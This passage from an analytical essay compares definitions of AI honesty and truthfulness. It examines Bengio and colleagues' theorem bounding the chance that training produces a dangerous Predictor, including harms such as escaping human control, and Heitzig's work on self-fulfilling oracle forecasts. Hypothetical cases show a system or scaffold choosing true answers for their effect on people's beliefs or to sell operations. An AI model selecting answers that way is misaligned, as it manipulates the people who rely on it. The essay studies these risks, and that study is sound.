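Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness. Suppose someone asks a system about the wind. Its answer is truthful if it matches the actual wind, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. If the wind gauge has jammed and the system has no information about the fault, it may answer "no wind" in a gale, which would be honest but not truthful.

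None of these definitions mentions a hearer, so a system could be honest in an answer that nobody read or that everybody refused to believe. In the case of the man's knee, the definitions make "5%" a dishonest answer if the system's own estimate of the risk is 10 per cent, even though hearing it would leave him with a more accurate belief.

Friedl and colleagues disagree with Bengio and colleagues about the patient with the mole, though. She asks whether it is dangerous, and one in fifty moles like hers is. If the system can answer only yes or no, the honest answer according to Friedl and colleagues is "no", because that is more likely to be right. By that standard, a doctor who flatly reassures the patient because she would believe it is also being honest. Bengio and colleagues' Predictor would answer "2%". A system that doesn't aim to be believed lacks the doctor's reason for leaving out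 the uncertainty, but somebody still has to design it to include it.

### What Bengio and colleagues prove

Bengio and colleagues also prove a theorem about serious harm, such as the system's escaping human control. They call a Predictor *dangerous* if releasing its answers, after a safety check, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. According to the theorem,

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

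Training starts from a Predictor chosen at random. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among possible starting points that fit the target about equally well. Training can multiply this share by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short if we assume that C is finite, and the difficult part is showing that C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 people, while the Predictor wrongly passes as safe 100 risky remarks to each of them. If each mistake independently had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

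They offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. But mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that lonely people benefit from avoiding their families might misjudge thousands of remarks at once. As for C, they argue that consequence-invariant training gives no direct reward for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. That seems reasonable, but nobody has measured C or R for a real system.

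The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, ordinary mistakes due to missing data, or data that somebody has rigged. Bengio and colleagues also haven't written the program that would label the data; they only list what it must do.

The training rule matters more than the theorem for the question of belief. A Predictor that slightly favoured convincing answers wouldn't count as dangerous unless this led to one of the specified harms. The training rule is meant to ensure that the Predictor isn't rewarded for being convincing.

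### Forecasts that make themselves true

Heitzig doesn't mind an oracle influencing people, but objects to counterfactual questions, which are about a world in which nobody reads the answer. The asker does read it, so the answer describes the wrong world. Investors who have read a forecast want to know what the company will make given that people have read it. For the company in the table, the forecast should be 10.5, the only figure that is still correct after people have seen it.

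But several figures may pass this test. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle says 10 per cent, the investors lose heart and 10 per cent becomes correct, but if it says 90 per cent, they fund her and 90 per cent becomes correct. An oracle that chose 90 per cent would be accurate only because people believed it, and its choice would have determined the startup's chances. An oracle can therefore be accurate and still choose its answers for their effect on people's beliefs.

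Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the program around the Predictor, which they call the *scaffold*. The scaffold must follow explicit rules that people can inspect. For example, it might choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm.

Heitzig prefers to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. A fixed rule picks the smallest set that contains exactly the outcomes that could result if people acted on any part of the answer, or on none of it. In simple cases where the answer has to be a single range, the range runs from what would happen if the oracle stayed silent to the figure people would reach by repeatedly asking for an updated forecast. For the company in the table, the range would be 6 to 10.5, if investors react to a range no more extremely than they would to the figures in it.

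This seems a serious drawback, because only one figure was self-fulfilling in that case, so there was nothing to choose between. Heitzig also works out a version of the startup example in which the founder has a 40 per cent chance if the oracle stays silent. The smallest set then runs from 10 to about 26 per cent, with a few scattered values up to 40. It leaves out 90 per cent, which would also have come true. Another rule, which includes all the self-fulfilling single figures, gives a range from 10 to 90 per cent. Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules "a real modelling decision". The oracle's designer now makes that decision instead of the oracle, and investors will presumably react differently to the two answers.

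### Whether the aim has only moved

A designer may well build an answering system because she wants people to have true beliefs, just as a clockmaker may give his clock large numerals because he wants the whole village to know the time. But the clock doesn't show a different time to a villager who distrusts it. The clockmaker's aim explains why the clock exists, whereas step 4 concerns a speaker who chooses words according to whether they will be believed. Attributing the belief aim to the designer rather than the system matters if her aim stops influencing individual answers once she has built the system.

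The asker also wants her own beliefs to be true. If she chooses the questions and the level of detail, nobody else has to choose for her. This works best for people who already know a fair amount, since a patient who doesn't know that moles can change won't ask how quickly hers might change.

A more worrying possibility is that the scaffold has the aim. The scaffold can withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Suppose a violent man asks where his former wife lives. The answer is dangerous because he would believe it and go there, so the scaffold withholds it. The system as a whole then takes account of what he would believe, even though the Predictor has no stake in whether he believes it. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and want any goals in the system to be in the scaffold, where people can see them, rather than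 hidden in the Predictor.

A less careful company could use the same forecasts to decide which answers would sell the most operations. Like the doctor in section 6, it could choose among true sentences about a patient's mole, so it wouldn't have to release anything false. If it tried several of these sentences on patients and kept the one that led to the most bookings, it would be selecting answers for their effect on hearers, as the drug company did, without retraining the Predictor.

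Bengio and colleagues' rules for the scaffold are meant to prevent this. They list accuracy, consistency and safety among the acceptable criteria, but not sales. Whether a patient could rely on those rules would depend on who inspected the scaffold and whether they also checked how the company chose the wording on her screen.
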